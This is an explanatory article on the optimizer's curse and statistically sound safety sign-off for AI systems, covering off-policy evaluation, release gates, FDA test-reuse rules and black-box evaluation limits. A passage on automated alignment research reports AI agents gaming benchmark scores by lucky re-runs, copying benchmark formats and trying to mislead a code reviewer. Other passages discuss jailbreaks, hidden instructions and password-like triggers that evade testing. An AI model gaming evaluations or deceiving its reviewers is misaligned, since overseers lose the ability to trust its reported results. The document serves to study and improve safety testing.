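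The standard method in such cases is the *doubly robust* estimator. It predicts each person's outcome under the new rule and then corrects the prediction with the recorded outcome, if the old policy happened to take the action that the new rule would take. For those people, the estimate is

prediction + (recorded outcome − prediction) / p

where p is the probability that the old policy would take that action. For everyone else, the estimate is the prediction alone.

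Suppose the old policy made offers by coin toss, so p is 0.5. One customer would spend 10 on average after an offer but happened to spend 12, and the new rule selects this customer partly because of that luck. A model trained on this record might predict 11, which gives an estimate of 11 + (12 − 11)/0.5 = 13. If the analyst refits the model without this customer and it predicts 10, the estimate becomes 10 + (12 − 10)/0.5 = 14. The prediction now equals the true average, but the estimate is further from it. This happens because the correction term doubles the gap between actual and predicted spending, and that gap grew from 1 to 2.

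If the rule had been independent of these outcomes, it would have selected unlucky customers as often as lucky ones, and the errors would have cancelled. Refitting the predictive model doesn't restore that balance, because the rule is frozen and the same lucky customers are still in it. In general, the original estimate minus the refitted one is exactly

(1/n) Σ (1 − wᵢ)(Mᵢ − M′ᵢ)

where Mᵢ and M′ᵢ are the original and refitted predictions for person i under the new rule. The weight wᵢ is 1/p if the old policy took the rule's action and 0 if it didn't. For the customer in the example, the term is (1 − 2)(11 − 10), or −1. If the original model's predictions are too high mainly for people whose outcomes it saw under the rule's action, the sum is negative and refitting raises the estimate.

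Li tested this in eight settings with simulated outcomes, where the true value of every rule was known. The ordinary estimate was too high by 6% to 39% of the true value. Refitting only the predictive model made the error 16% to 36% larger in all eight. Three randomized trials, two in marketing and one in job training, showed no substantial overestimate to begin with, so reusing data doesn't always do noticeable harm. Li also tested whether the effect arose because the rule and the estimator used the same kind of model. When they used different kinds, refitting still made the estimate more optimistic on four of five datasets and made almost no difference on the fifth.

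Splitting the data before learning the rule did work. The analyst learns a new rule on part of the data, tests it on the rest, repeats this for each part and averages the results. Measured against the true values of the rules it tested, this estimate had an error 58 to 92% smaller than the ordinary estimate's. But it describes the average performance of rules learned from somewhat smaller samples. The organization will use one rule learned from all the data, and that rule has not been tested on separate data.

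The two values were close in Li's data. In the two original simulated settings, the split estimate differed from the true value of the full-data rule by +0.017 and −0.019, compared with +0.181 and +0.237 for the ordinary estimate. But the two values were far apart in the earlier example with 100 kinds of office task, where the policy tuned on all three measurements did some good on average and policies tuned on only two did net harm. An average can also meet a limit that one of the policies exceeds. If five training runs produce assistants with violation rates of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 11%, the average is 3%, which meets a 4% limit, but the developers might release the fifth assistant. The average is therefore useful for choosing between training methods, but approving a particular assistant requires a bound for that assistant, such as the one from a held-out test.

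Estimates were again less reliable when the new rule differed more from the old policy. Li varied the old policy that produced the records and tested a simpler estimator that uses only weights, counting it as a failure if its typical error exceeded 10%. With the least random old policies, the estimator failed in 8% of settings when the old policy used the same scores as the new rule, 13% when it was a different but plausible rule, and 32% when it was unrelated.

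### A bell curve fitted to the costs

Selection can make a 5% violation rate look like 3%, but a wrong assumption about the shape of the cost distribution can do far more damage. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) allowed at most a 2% chance that the total cost of a run would exceed a set amount. In the EcoAnt task, a simulated four-legged robot had to run forward on a limited battery, and in the PointGoal task, an agent had to reach targets while avoiding hazards.

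A common shortcut is to measure the mean and standard deviation of the cost and assume that it follows a bell curve. After training, the permitted cost was typically 6.1 standard deviations above the mean in EcoAnt and 5.0 in PointGoal, so violations look almost impossible under this assumption. Cantelli's inequality also uses only the mean and standard deviation, but it holds for every distribution. If the permitted cost is z standard deviations above the mean, the chance of exceeding it is at most 1/(1 + z²).

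| Task | Violation rate predicted by a bell curve | Measured violation rate | Upper bound from Cantelli's inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| EcoAnt | about 1 in a billion | 0.2% | 2.6% |
| PointGoal | a few in 10 million | 1.1% | 3.8% |

The bell curve understated the violation rate by a factor of about two million in EcoAnt and thirty thousand in PointGoal because it doesn't allow for how often a run goes badly wrong. Tuning the policy on the same runs didn't cause this error, which would be just as large for a policy that nobody had selected. More runs wouldn't fix it either, since they would only give more precise estimates of the same mean and standard deviation.

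The exact binomial bound for held-out runs relies on counts of violations, so it doesn't depend on the shape of the cost distribution. At PointGoal's violation rate of 1.1%, 400 fresh runs would include at least one violation about 99% of the time. At EcoAnt's rate of 0.2%, it would take about 1,500 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing one.

Counts are less useful for guiding training, since a small batch of runs will contain few violations or none. On EcoAnt, a method that trained on violation counts settled at a violation rate of 3.0% and ended over the 2% limit in all 30 training runs. Training with Cantelli's inequality kept all 30 within the limit, but the average reward was 81 instead of 203.

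### From simulators to deployed systems

Simulators let researchers change one thing at a time. Lee and colleagues could raise the old policy's cost from 0.09 to 0.11 without changing anything else about the problems. Li could freeze a rule and refit only the predictive model. Experiments like these can establish what causes an error and rule out a remedy. Refitting the predictive model failed even though the estimator had the exact probabilities of the old policy's actions and there was no distribution shift, so it would be surprising if refitting worked better under harder conditions.

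The size of an error is much less likely to carry over. Seven of Li's eight settings described the same people and differed only in their simulated outcomes, yet the overestimates in those seven ranged from 6% to 39%. Li also used records of 11,400 pairs of twins, in which one twin's outcome shows roughly what would have happened to the other. Refitting the predictive model made the estimate more optimistic here too, but error levels and warning thresholds from the simulations didn't carry over to the twins. Developers therefore can't apply a correction factor from a published simulation to their own system.

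Real records also lack information that a simulator provides, such as the exact probabilities of the old policy's actions. When Li replaced these with estimates, the failure rate of the estimator that relies on weights alone rose from 6% to between 37% and 63%, depending on the estimation method. The old policy in these tests was unusually hard to reconstruct, so real failure rates might be lower. The doubly robust estimator was hardly affected. A standard warning sign, the *effective sample size*, also became unreliable. It measures how many records contribute meaningfully to a weighted average. With exact probabilities, it was good at identifying risky estimates, but with the crudest estimated probabilities, the worst estimates looked safest by this measure. An assistant's developers can avoid this problem by recording the probability of each action when the assistant takes it.

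A simulator's designers also define harm in advance. In the random decision problems, the cost of an action is the number the program assigned to it, recorded without error. A simulated assistant's true cost can match its estimated cost perfectly while the assistant still causes harms that the designers never included.

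## What happens in published studies and in automated alignment research

Outside a simulator, nobody knows a policy's true cost or benefit, so readers depend on the estimate the researchers publish. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) looked for papers in *Management Science* that fit a model to data, use it to choose decisions such as prices or treatments, and report an improvement. Of the 55 they found, 53 calculated the improvement from a fitted model's predictions.

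### Fifty-three papers and their justifications

A keyword search for the years 2015 to 2024 returned 875 papers. A language model picked out 111 candidates from their titles and abstracts, and Bastani and colleagues read these in full. The screening looked for abstracts that report an improvement, so the rate of 53 out of 55 applies to papers of that kind and could be different for the whole journal.

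Of the 53 papers, 35 used the same model to choose decisions and to evaluate them. The others generally evaluated them with a model of the same type with re-estimated parameters. Using the same model twice repeats whatever errors the optimizer exploited. Nine papers gave a confidence interval for the improvement, but none of the intervals accounted for the optimization.

Many papers gave no reason to trust the estimate. The rest relied on one or more of these:

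| Justification or precaution | Papers, out of 53 |
|---|---|
| The model predicts accurately | 25 |
| The results are stable, for example when researchers refit the model on resampled data | 19 |
| The researchers tested the model's predictions on held-out data, but not the policy | 11 |
| The predicted probabilities are well calibrated | 7 |
| The researchers fitted a separate evaluation model on held-out data | 4 |
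| The optimizer allowed for uncertain parameters | 3 |
| The researchers adjusted the estimate for bias | 2 |

Authors also appeal to random assignment of the recorded decisions, or to a type of model flexible enough to include the true one. None of the 53 papers had data from a randomized trial. The survey doesn't measure how wrong any of the published gains are.

### Why a second model can repeat the error

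Evaluating a policy with a separate model fitted on held-out data is much weaker than a true held-out test, because the second model only predicts the results of decisions that nobody has tried. If it has the same errors as the first model, it will show the same false gain.

Bastani and colleagues prove this with two constructed examples. To illustrate the simpler one with numbers, suppose a drug's benefit rises linearly to 100 at a dose of 0.99, then drops to zero at a dose of 1. The records cover all doses evenly, and a researcher fits a straight line through the origin. The line accounts for 96% of the variation in benefit, but it puts the best dose at 1, where it predicts a benefit of 99.5 and the true benefit is zero. A second line fitted to separate data would be nearly identical, and unlimited data wouldn't correct the error.

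A more flexible model could capture the drop, but flexible models need *regularization*, which pulls uncertain estimates toward simpler values and can cause errors. In the second example, nearly all the refugees in the records went to city B rather than city A. Each refugee's outcome is 10x in either city, where x is a personal characteristic that averages zero. With so few refugees in A, the records give little evidence of whether x affects outcomes everywhere or only in B. Regularization splits the effect evenly, into 5x everywhere and another 5x in B.

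The model's predictions for B are then correct. But for a refugee with x = −1, the model predicts −10 in B and −5 in A, so the optimizer picks A, where the true outcome is also −10. If x follows a standard bell curve, the false gain averages about 2 per refugee. A second model with the same regularization would split the effect the same way and give nearly the same false gain.

These examples prove that none of the usual justifications, even combined, guarantees an accurate estimate, but they don't show how often the problem arises. In the refugee example, the error would eventually disappear with more data if the share of refugees in A stayed fixed. It persists in the proof because that share shrinks as the sample grows.

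The model is wrong in the same way each time about rarely tried decisions, whereas the errors in Smith and Winkler's theorem are random noise. Most of the corrections described earlier assume unbiased estimates, so they wouldn't help here. It would help to try the chosen decisions and record the outcomes.

### Refugee matching, simulated and real

Resettlement agencies decide which city each refugee goes to. Two published studies proposed assigning refugees according to their predicted chance of finding work in each city, and estimated that employment would rise by 22 to 75%. Both evaluated the assignments with fitted models.

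Bastani and colleagues simulated this problem with 43 cities, using published statistics about the refugees in one of the studies. They designed the simulation so that no assignment could help. Some refugees were more employable and some cities had more jobs, but no refugee was especially suited to any city. Since every city was full, moving one refugee to a better city meant moving another to a worse one. They trained models on 33,000 simulated refugees and used them to assign 1,000 more. The method of the original 2018 study gave an estimated gain of around 60%, although the true gain was zero.

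Two other types of model also gave false gains, though smaller ones. Evaluating the assignments with models refitted on resampled data didn't reliably help. The bias was as large as before for one type, and it shrank but stayed large for another. It mostly disappeared for the third, but Bastani and colleagues saw sizable errors from that type in other versions of the simulation.

They also tried *inverse probability weighting*, which drops the prediction from the doubly robust estimator and uses only the recorded outcomes of refugees whose city is the same under the old and new assignments. This estimate was unbiased but very noisy. If the 43 cities were the same size, the two assignments would agree for only about 23 of the 1,000 refugees, and an employment rate measured on 23 people has a standard error of about 10 percentage points.

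Bastani and colleagues sent their critique to the researchers behind both studies before publishing it. Bansak, Paulson and colleagues responded in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* (2026) by re-evaluating the original 2018 assignments with real employment records that were not used to train the models. In those records, 33.7% of refugees found work. The table gives the estimated gain in percentage points, with 95% intervals. Pooling treats the smallest cities as one destination, which reduces noise.

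| Method | Gain | Gain with small cities pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted model alone | 13.2 | 12.5 |
| Inverse probability weighting | 14.2 (−0.4 to 28.8) | 17.7 (4.2 to 31.1) |
| Doubly robust | 9.6 (−4.5 to 23.6) | 14.6 (1.4 to 27.7) |
| Doubly robust, using each city's observed share of matches | 10.8 (1.1 to 20.6) | 14.7 (5.1 to 24.3) |

Bansak and colleagues conclude that the winner's curse did not drive the original results. They suggest that their models shrink predictions toward the average, and so may understate how much the choice of city matters. The estimates from recorded outcomes partly support them, since they are about as high as the model's, but the intervals are wide. Even the narrowest interval with pooling, 5.1 to 24.3, is consistent with a true gain less than half the model's 12.5. With newer data and different models, the fitted model gave a gain of 8.4 points, and inverse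 probability weighting gave 4.3, with an interval from −7.0 to 15.7.

The two papers are compatible. The simulation shows that the original method could report a large gain even if there were none. The re-evaluation suggests that there was a real gain in this case, which the fitted model alone could not have established.

### Choosing a policy that a test can confirm

*Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (Bastani et al., 2025) proposes coping with noisy tests by considering the later test when choosing the policy. A policy that departs from the old one almost everywhere has few matching records, so even a real improvement may be impossible to confirm. The method therefore looks for the best trade-offs between the expected improvement and the expected *z-score*, which is the improvement divided by its standard error. Policies with a high z-score usually choose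 partly at random. They shift the old policy's probabilities toward the options that look better, and shift them less where outcomes are erratic.

In one trial, researchers randomly sent pharmacy customers one of 22 text messages about flu vaccination, or none. A model trained on data from 474,667 people estimated that sending each person the message with the highest predicted benefit would raise vaccinations by 20%. On the remaining 203,429 people, the estimated rise was 3.5% and not statistically significant. Only about 4.5% of them, or roughly 9,000 people, had been randomly assigned the message the policy would have chosen.

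The new method found a policy with a similar estimated improvement that was significant at the 95% level. A more cautious policy kept about half of the improvement and was significant at the 99% level. The method makes a real improvement easier to confirm, but it doesn't correct the in-sample estimate, since the model's predictions for these policies were also much too high.

The stated confidence is probably somewhat too high. The paper describes the two policies by their test results, which suggests that the researchers picked them after testing many policies on the same records. The paper itself recommends picking a single policy before the test.

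The refugee-assignment experiment used 33,782 simulated refugees, 9,455 of them for testing. The researchers varied how much a refugee's chance of work depended on the city:

| Typical variation in a refugee's chance of work between cities | Policy with the highest predicted employment | Policies from the new method |
|---|---|---|
| None | No true gain was possible | None significant |
| 3.7 points | Not significant | Similar gains, significant at up to 99% |
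| 7.4 points | Barely significant at 95% | Similar gains, significant at 99% |

The model predicted large gains in all three cases, including the one where no gain was possible. The new method serves the same purpose as the extra margin in Seldonian candidate selection.

### AI agents as the optimizers

Alignment researchers now use AI agents to run long searches of this kind. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built agents on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The agents tried to reduce ten failures, including deception, flattery and obeying instructions hidden in documents, in small open models. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes, saw the model's scores and tried again. The agents proposed 1,601 methods in total.

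The score was the share of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect result that a method closed. The agents optimized the geometric mean of this share over three to five benchmarks, which falls to zero if any one of them fails to improve. Other data had different roles:

| Data | Effect on the search | How to read the result |
|---|---|---|
| Three to five benchmarks for each failure | Agents saw the scores and optimized them | In-sample estimate |
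| One more benchmark for each failure | Hidden from the agents, but researchers used it to choose among the leading methods | Held-out for the top-ranked method, slightly optimistic for the chosen one |
| Tests of knowledge, arithmetic and instruction-following | Methods that clearly lowered a score were disqualified | A constraint |
| Audits with Petri | None | Held-out estimate |

Petri is an open-source tool in which one language model improvises conversations meant to provoke a failure. A language model then grades the worst behaviour from 1 to 10, where lower is safer.

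Choosing by score alone was enough to make the best of the twenty office assistants look too safe. Chen and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that an agent "cannot overfit a benchmark" because their agents saw scores but never the benchmark questions. They note later that the winning score is the best of roughly 150, so it is biased upward.

We can roughly estimate this bias. The benchmarks average about 200 questions each, so a score near 50% has a standard error of 3.5 points. If 150 equally good methods had independent errors, the top score would be about 9 points too high on one benchmark, or nearly 5 on an average of four. The real bias is probably smaller, because the methods differ in quality and are tested on the same questions.

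Luck on this scale can't explain the largest results. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, compared with 20% for human researchers. But the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, so the comparison is weak evidence of who would do better under equal conditions.

### How well the gains carried over

On the benchmark hidden from the agents, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model for all ten failures. If training had made no difference, this would happen about one time in a thousand. However, some of the hidden benchmarks were very similar to the optimized ones. For power seeking, the hidden benchmark used different games from the same collection.

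The researchers then used the hidden benchmark to choose among the top methods, usually three. If three methods are equally good, picking the highest scorer adds about 0.85 standard errors to its score, or 3 points on 200 questions. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark is no longer an untouched test of the chosen method, so they rely on Petri audits instead. In those audits, the chosen methods were safer than the untrained models for almost every type of failure and conversation length.

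For two failures, they also audited methods from further down the ranking, with 100 audits each:

| Method | Deception | Hidden instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom of the ranking | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the median | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Nearly all of the improvement came between the bottom and the middle of the ranking. Chen and colleagues suggest that there may be nothing more to learn from the benchmarks, that the small models may have reached their limit, or that improvement may continue too slowly for this test to detect. The optimizer's curse could also contribute if luck determines much of the order in the top half. The model trained with the lowest-ranked deception method did better than the untrained model on the benchmarks but worse in the audits.

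Optimizing a single benchmark worked much less well. One team optimized a benchmark for resisting hidden instructions and closed 70.9% of the gap on it. The same method closed 2.0% of the gap on one related benchmark and widened it by 11.9% on another. Chen and colleagues repeated this with three teams working on *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. Each team optimized a different benchmark, and the median agent's best method closed between 24% and 79% of the gap. On benchmarks the teams hadn't optimized, the winning methods produced almost no change on average.

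A gap this large probably arose mainly because the methods had learned something specific to the benchmark, such as its format. Optimism bias can't explain most of it, because luck might add 9 points to a score, but not 70. The methods would have kept most of their gain on fresh questions in the same format, so holding out part of the benchmark can't reveal this problem, though it does protect against luck in the choice of questions.

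### Repeating a run until it scores well

A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods as cheating, and Chen and colleagues excluded them. In 26 cases, the agent re-ran an unchanged model hoping for a luckier score, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Other agents copied a benchmark's format in their training data or tried to mislead the reviewer that approved their code. Only one flagged method, a lucky re-run of a method that already worked, reached the top three in its ranking, and none became a reported result.

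The re-runs are a pure case of the optimizer's curse, since their scores differ only by luck. Picking the best of many small variations on one idea is honest, but it favours lucky scores almost as much. For flattery, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-flattering answers, so excluding the cheating leaves most of the bias in place.

### A check that only catches clear failures

The agents also had to preserve the model's general abilities. The evaluator gave each trained model 300 questions on academic subjects, 200 arithmetic problems and 200 prompts with checkable instructions. A method failed only if its 95% interval on one of these tests lay entirely below the untrained model's interval. This meant a score could fall by roughly 11 to 13 points before the method failed, according to Chen and colleagues.

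Instruction-following fell for all ten reported methods, and for five of them it fell by 9.5 to 12.0 points. All ten still passed, because the check counted a drop only if the two intervals did not overlap. That is more lenient than an ordinary test of the difference, which would detect a drop of about 8 or 9 points at these sample sizes and would have failed all five. The smaller drops are also hard to dismiss as noise because all ten scores fell, although some of the methods share an untrained model and therefore a baseline score.

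Here a method passes unless the data show that it is worse. A safety limit should instead require evidence that the method is acceptable, which can be done with an upper confidence bound. Suppose developers would accept a drop of at most 5 points. With 200 prompts and independent errors, the 95% upper bound on the drop would be about 7 points even if the measured drop were zero, so the model couldn't pass. Comparing the two models prompt by prompt might lower the bound, but otherwise the developers would need more prompts.

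The same kind of check affected two larger searches, in which twelve agents worked for a week on models with 32 and 72 billion weights. One rule was that the trained model must not refuse harmless requests more often than the untrained one. On a scale from 1 to 10 for unnecessary refusals, the untrained 32-billion-weight model scored 1.011, and the upper end of its interval was 1.024. A method failed only if the lower end of its interval was above 1.024. The winning method scored 1.047, but its interval began at 1.024, so it passed. The winner for the larger model passed by 0.001.

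This constraint was active, and its margin was in the wrong direction. The check subtracts a margin from the measured figure before comparing it with the limit, whereas a cautious developer would add one. The search therefore ended at the point where the check stopped detecting violations. In the 32-billion-weight search, 69 of the 73 rejected submissions failed on refusals, and the best of them had more than twice the winner's safety score. The winners' extra refusals were tiny on a ten-point scale, but the same rule applied to a serious harm would approve any increase too small to detect in the sample.

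Public descriptions of the capability results are less careful than the paper. The paper's main text says the reported methods "largely" preserve general capability, and its appendix gives the drops. Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the version on Anthropic's research blog, also says "largely" in its summary but omits the word from the main results. Anthropic's own account says the fixes came "without degrading capabilities" and doesn't mention that instruction-following fell in all ten cases.

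### When the audit becomes the target

Chen and colleagues also used Claude Sonnet 5 to align an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its alignment training. The agent could create training data but not new training methods. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used about 2,400 examples and reached a Petri alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released Claude Opus 4.8.

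This time the agent optimized the Petri scores directly, whereas in the main experiments Petri was the untouched test. The winning model's 65% is therefore an in-sample estimate, and Chen and colleagues report no other test of its alignment. If fifty solutions were equally good and their errors independent, the highest score would be about 2.2 standard errors too high on average. The released model, which scored 72%, was not selected by this search, so the true difference between the two models is probably somewhat larger than 7 points.

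The agent may also have found training data that works mainly in conversations like Petri's, just as the single-benchmark teams found methods that worked only on their own benchmark. Chen and colleagues partly guarded against this by rejecting solutions that made the model more likely to recognize a test or refuse harmless requests. They also caution that the result covers only the ten failures they measured. The agent didn't optimize for the public benchmarks from their main experiments here, so those benchmarks could have provided a separate test, although a model this capable may already score near the top on some of them.

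## What this requires of an AI safety sign-off

A sign-off is the decision that a system is safe enough for its next use, together with the evidence behind it. For the office assistant, the next use might be a trial with two hundred employees or a public release. A procedure that avoids the errors covered so far has six steps:

1. Set the limit and define the harm in advance. Decide who or what will judge each run, how many runs the test will have, and how many violations the system may commit.
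2. Record every candidate, including the abandoned ones.
3. Freeze the whole system, including its weights, prompts, tools, filters and thresholds.
4. Have people who didn't tune the system test it on samples that nobody has used before.
5. Report an upper confidence bound as well as the measured rate.
6. Once a test result has changed the system, retire the test or correct for its reuse.

Defining the harm after the test is another way of picking a lucky result. Suppose a forbidden deletion has ten reasonable definitions, and the assistant's true rate of forbidden deletions is exactly at the limit under each. If a test has a 5% chance of wrongly passing the assistant under any one definition, and the errors are independent, the assistant would pass under at least one definition about 40% of the time.

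A fresh test is valid no matter how many candidates the developers tried during tuning, but not if they ran the sign-off test on several candidates and reported only the one that passed. An outsider needs the full record to tell these cases apart.

### A release gate with a 1% limit

Let the limit be one run in 100 with a forbidden deletion. As calculated earlier, 299 fresh runs without a violation are enough for 95% confidence, so an assistant exactly at the limit passes about 5% of the time. Now suppose that after each failure the developers retrain the assistant and test it on 299 new runs, up to five times. If retraining never gets the rate below 1%, the chance that at least one version passes can be as high as

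1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%

The stated error rate applies to each single test, not to the rule of testing until something passes. The result holds even if the developers use each failure to design the next version, as long as the runs are new each time. The 23% is a worst case, because a later pass is correct if retraining really does bring the policy's failure rate well below 1%.

To keep the total error at 5%, the developers can allow 1% for each attempt. They then need 0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.01, which gives 459 clean runs each time instead of 299. The longer test also rejects more good assistants, unless it allows a violation or two:

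| Runs per attempt | Violations allowed | Chance that one of five versions at the 1% limit passes | Chance that a version with a 0.1% rate passes an attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 22% | 74% |
| 459 | 0 | 4.9% | 63% |
| 662 | 1 | 4.9% | 86% |
| 838 | 2 | 4.9% | 95% |

A test that allows no violations can stop at the first one, so it rejects bad versions after few runs. An assistant with a true violation rate of 5% fails after 20 runs on average, which leaves the remaining runs unused for the next attempt.

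Developers who can't say how many attempts they'll need can give the first attempt half of the 5%, the second a quarter, and so on. The first attempt then requires 368 clean runs, and each later attempt requires about 69 more than the one before. Giving the assistant a new name or version number doesn't restart the count if the developers will release whichever version passes first.

### Fixing the failures that a test finds

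Developers should fix the failures a test reveals. If a test shows that an assistant deletes payroll files, they shouldn't leave it that way to keep the statistics valid. But the repaired assistant is a new policy, and the old test can't show whether the repair worked.

If the assistant makes forbidden deletions in 300 unusual folder layouts, each of which comes up once in 10,000 runs, its violation rate is 3%. A test of 299 runs would then produce about nine violations, mostly in different layouts. If the developers fix those nine layouts and repeat the same 299 runs, the runs will be clean, but the true rate will have fallen only to 2.91%. The chance of seeing no violations in 299 new runs would be about one in 7,000. If a single bug had caused all nine deletions, the repair might have removed the whole problem. The old runs would be clean in either case, so the developers need new runs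 to tell the two apart.

Some repairs let the developers keep part of the old evidence. Suppose the assistant had one violation in 299 runs, which gives an upper bound of about 1.6%. The developers respond with a stricter filter that ends a run whenever it blocks an action. This filter can only remove violations, so the 1.6% bound still holds for the new system. Even if the filter would have stopped the one violation in the test, the developers can't lower the bound to 1%, the figure for zero violations, because they chose the filter after seeing that violation.

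As with the 150 assistants, the same 459 tasks can serve all five attempts if the testers report only that a version failed. If they share the transcripts, the next attempt needs 459 new tasks. Developers can get most of the benefit of both reusing tasks and learning from failures by keeping one set of tasks to learn from and another that only the testers see. When the sign-off test turns up something serious, the testers should share it, even though they will then need a new test.

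### Rules for medical software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has already written guidance on this problem for software that marks suspicious areas in medical scans. *Computer-Assisted Detection Devices Applied to Radiology Images and Radiology Device Data*, issued in 2012 and updated in 2022, is non-binding and applies to a narrow class of products, but it addresses most of the six steps.

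The FDA recommends that manufacturers keep test data separate from development data and set the scoring method and main measures before the evaluation. Manufacturers may add difficult cases to the test, such as scans with small polyps, but they may not pick cases by how well the software did on them. Every performance figure should have a confidence interval, and manufacturers who make several claims should plan a statistical correction in advance. A change to the training data or the algorithm's parameters can be enough to make the FDA reconsider whether a cleared product is safe.

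The FDA discourages reusing test data because software can become tuned to it, "implicitly or explicitly". But scans with confirmed diagnoses are hard to get, so it allows reuse under certain controls:

- Manufacturers draw each test at random from a larger collection that grows over time. With a collection of 10,000 tasks, two tests of 459 would share about 21.
- They set a small, fixed limit on how often they use each case.
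- A "firewall" keeps the data away from everyone outside the assessment team, especially the algorithm's developers, who may see only summary results.
- A log records who used the data, under what conditions and with what result, including results the manufacturer never reported.

Manufacturers who reuse data should also report performance separately for old and new cases. A large gap suggests tuning, but this check easily misses moderate tuning. For example, the assistant might commit four violations in 800 reused tasks and four in 200 new ones. The rates are 0.5% and 2%, but if the true rates were equal, at least four of the eight violations would still fall among the new tasks about 6% of the time. The exact upper bound from the new tasks alone is about 4.5%. Signing off on a 1% limit requires enough new tasks to support the decision without the reused ones.

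### What AI developers do now

AI developers have emphasized containment and outside scrutiny more than rules for reusing tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) organizes safeguards by stage. During research, the company contains models in isolated computing environments. It adds alignment tests and close monitoring for internal use, and protection against misuse for public release. These stages fit the idea of a separate sign-off for each new use. OpenAI published the document after a July incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the incident showed isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models.

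Sign-off can also happen during training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally this would be a *safety case*, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power, but OpenAI describes that as an aspiration. Repeated checks during training would use up tests quickly, because a test becomes part of the tuning if developers roll back to an earlier checkpoint or change the training data whenever its result looks bad. The finished model then needs a different test.

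Several proposals concern who does the testing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes a US law that would include testing and auditing requirements and evaluators who work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic, which Amodei heads, has already begun working with such evaluators. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as outside groups and includes protocols for conflicts of interest, disputes and publication.

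Evaluators inside a company can see how many versions the developers tried and which results they left out, unlike outsiders who have only the finished model. But working closely with the developers makes it easier for test results to influence tuning. If evaluators discuss failures with the training team every week, their tests soon become in-sample. One solution is for some evaluators to help find problems while others keep the sign-off samples from the developers.

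The developer usually still makes the final decision. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can approve or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) points out that outside testing depends on companies' voluntary cooperation. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) proposes requiring frontier developers to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator and publish summaries of their test results. According to Quartz (2026), the proposal would also let the government block or delay releases that pose catastrophic risks. The rules would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, from companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending.

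A legal duty to test does little unless someone specifies what a pass requires. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, makes this criticism of OpenAI's proposal for governing frontier AI. It finds the measurement methods, the threshold definitions and the institutions that would carry out assessments far less developed than other parts, such as the overriding of state laws. A rule that requires "independent testing" but doesn't limit the number of attempts would allow the release gate with a 23% error rate. OpenAI has since backed two California bills that deal with part of this, one on independent safety assessments and the other on standards for AI auditors.

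### Situations that are rare in testing and common in use

Even a perfect fresh test measures harm only on the kind of tasks it contains. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) works out how large the error can be when the tester sees only a system's outputs. One example is a self-driving car that developers test almost entirely without snow and then sell to someone in a snowy region.

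The model has a *trigger*, some feature of the situation that makes an unsafe system behave differently from a safe one. The trigger appears with probability ε in testing and at least δ in use, and raises the average harm by L. With m test runs, any method of estimating the harm in use has an expected error, for either the safe or the unsafe system, of at least

(δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ

The factor (1 − ε)ᵐ is the probability that the trigger never appears in the test. If it never appears, the two systems give the same results, so any figure the tester reports will be badly wrong for one of them.

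Suppose the assistant makes a forbidden deletion in every shared folder that inherits its permissions, and nowhere else. These folders make up 0.1% of the test tasks but 40% of one customer's work. With 299 runs, the formula gives an expected error of at least 7.4 percentage points. In 74% of such tests, none of the runs involves one of these folders, so the assistant passes with no violations and then breaks the rules in 40% of the customer's runs.

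A larger test from the same mix of tasks doesn't solve this. Srivastava calculates that 2,996 runs give a 95% chance of including a one-in-1,000 trigger. But a test of that size would show about three violations, which puts the upper bound on the violation rate at roughly 0.26%, and the assistant would still pass. That bound applies only to the test's mix of tasks, so it doesn't limit the rate this customer would see.

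Testing each kind of situation separately works better. Requiring 299 clean runs in each of ten kinds of folder takes 2,990 runs, and the result no longer depends on how often each kind comes up in use. Running ten tests requires no statistical correction, because an assistant that is over the limit in any kind of folder would have to pass the test for that kind to be approved, which happens at most 5% of the time. The FDA similarly asks for enough cases from each important group of patients to estimate performance in that group. Separate testing only helps with the kinds of situation that someone has listed.

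Srivastava also proves that choosing test questions cleverly may not help. If the triggers are scattered at random over all possible inputs, the chance of hitting one in m questions is at most mε, however the tester chooses them. A trigger that works like a secret password could be practically impossible to find. Srivastava notes that these worst-case constructions don't imply that ordinary trained models behave this way. A tester who suspects shared folders can test more of them.

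Attackers also shift the mix of inputs, because they look for ones that work. If one prompt in 1,000 gets past the assistant's safeguards, an attacker who tries 1,000 independent prompts succeeds about 63% of the time. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) considers it "extremely likely" that evaluations will overlook important threats or fail to bring out everything a system can do. An average violation rate on ordinary tasks is the wrong measure for this danger, so the sign-off needs a separate test in which people try to break the system.

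### Models that recognize a test

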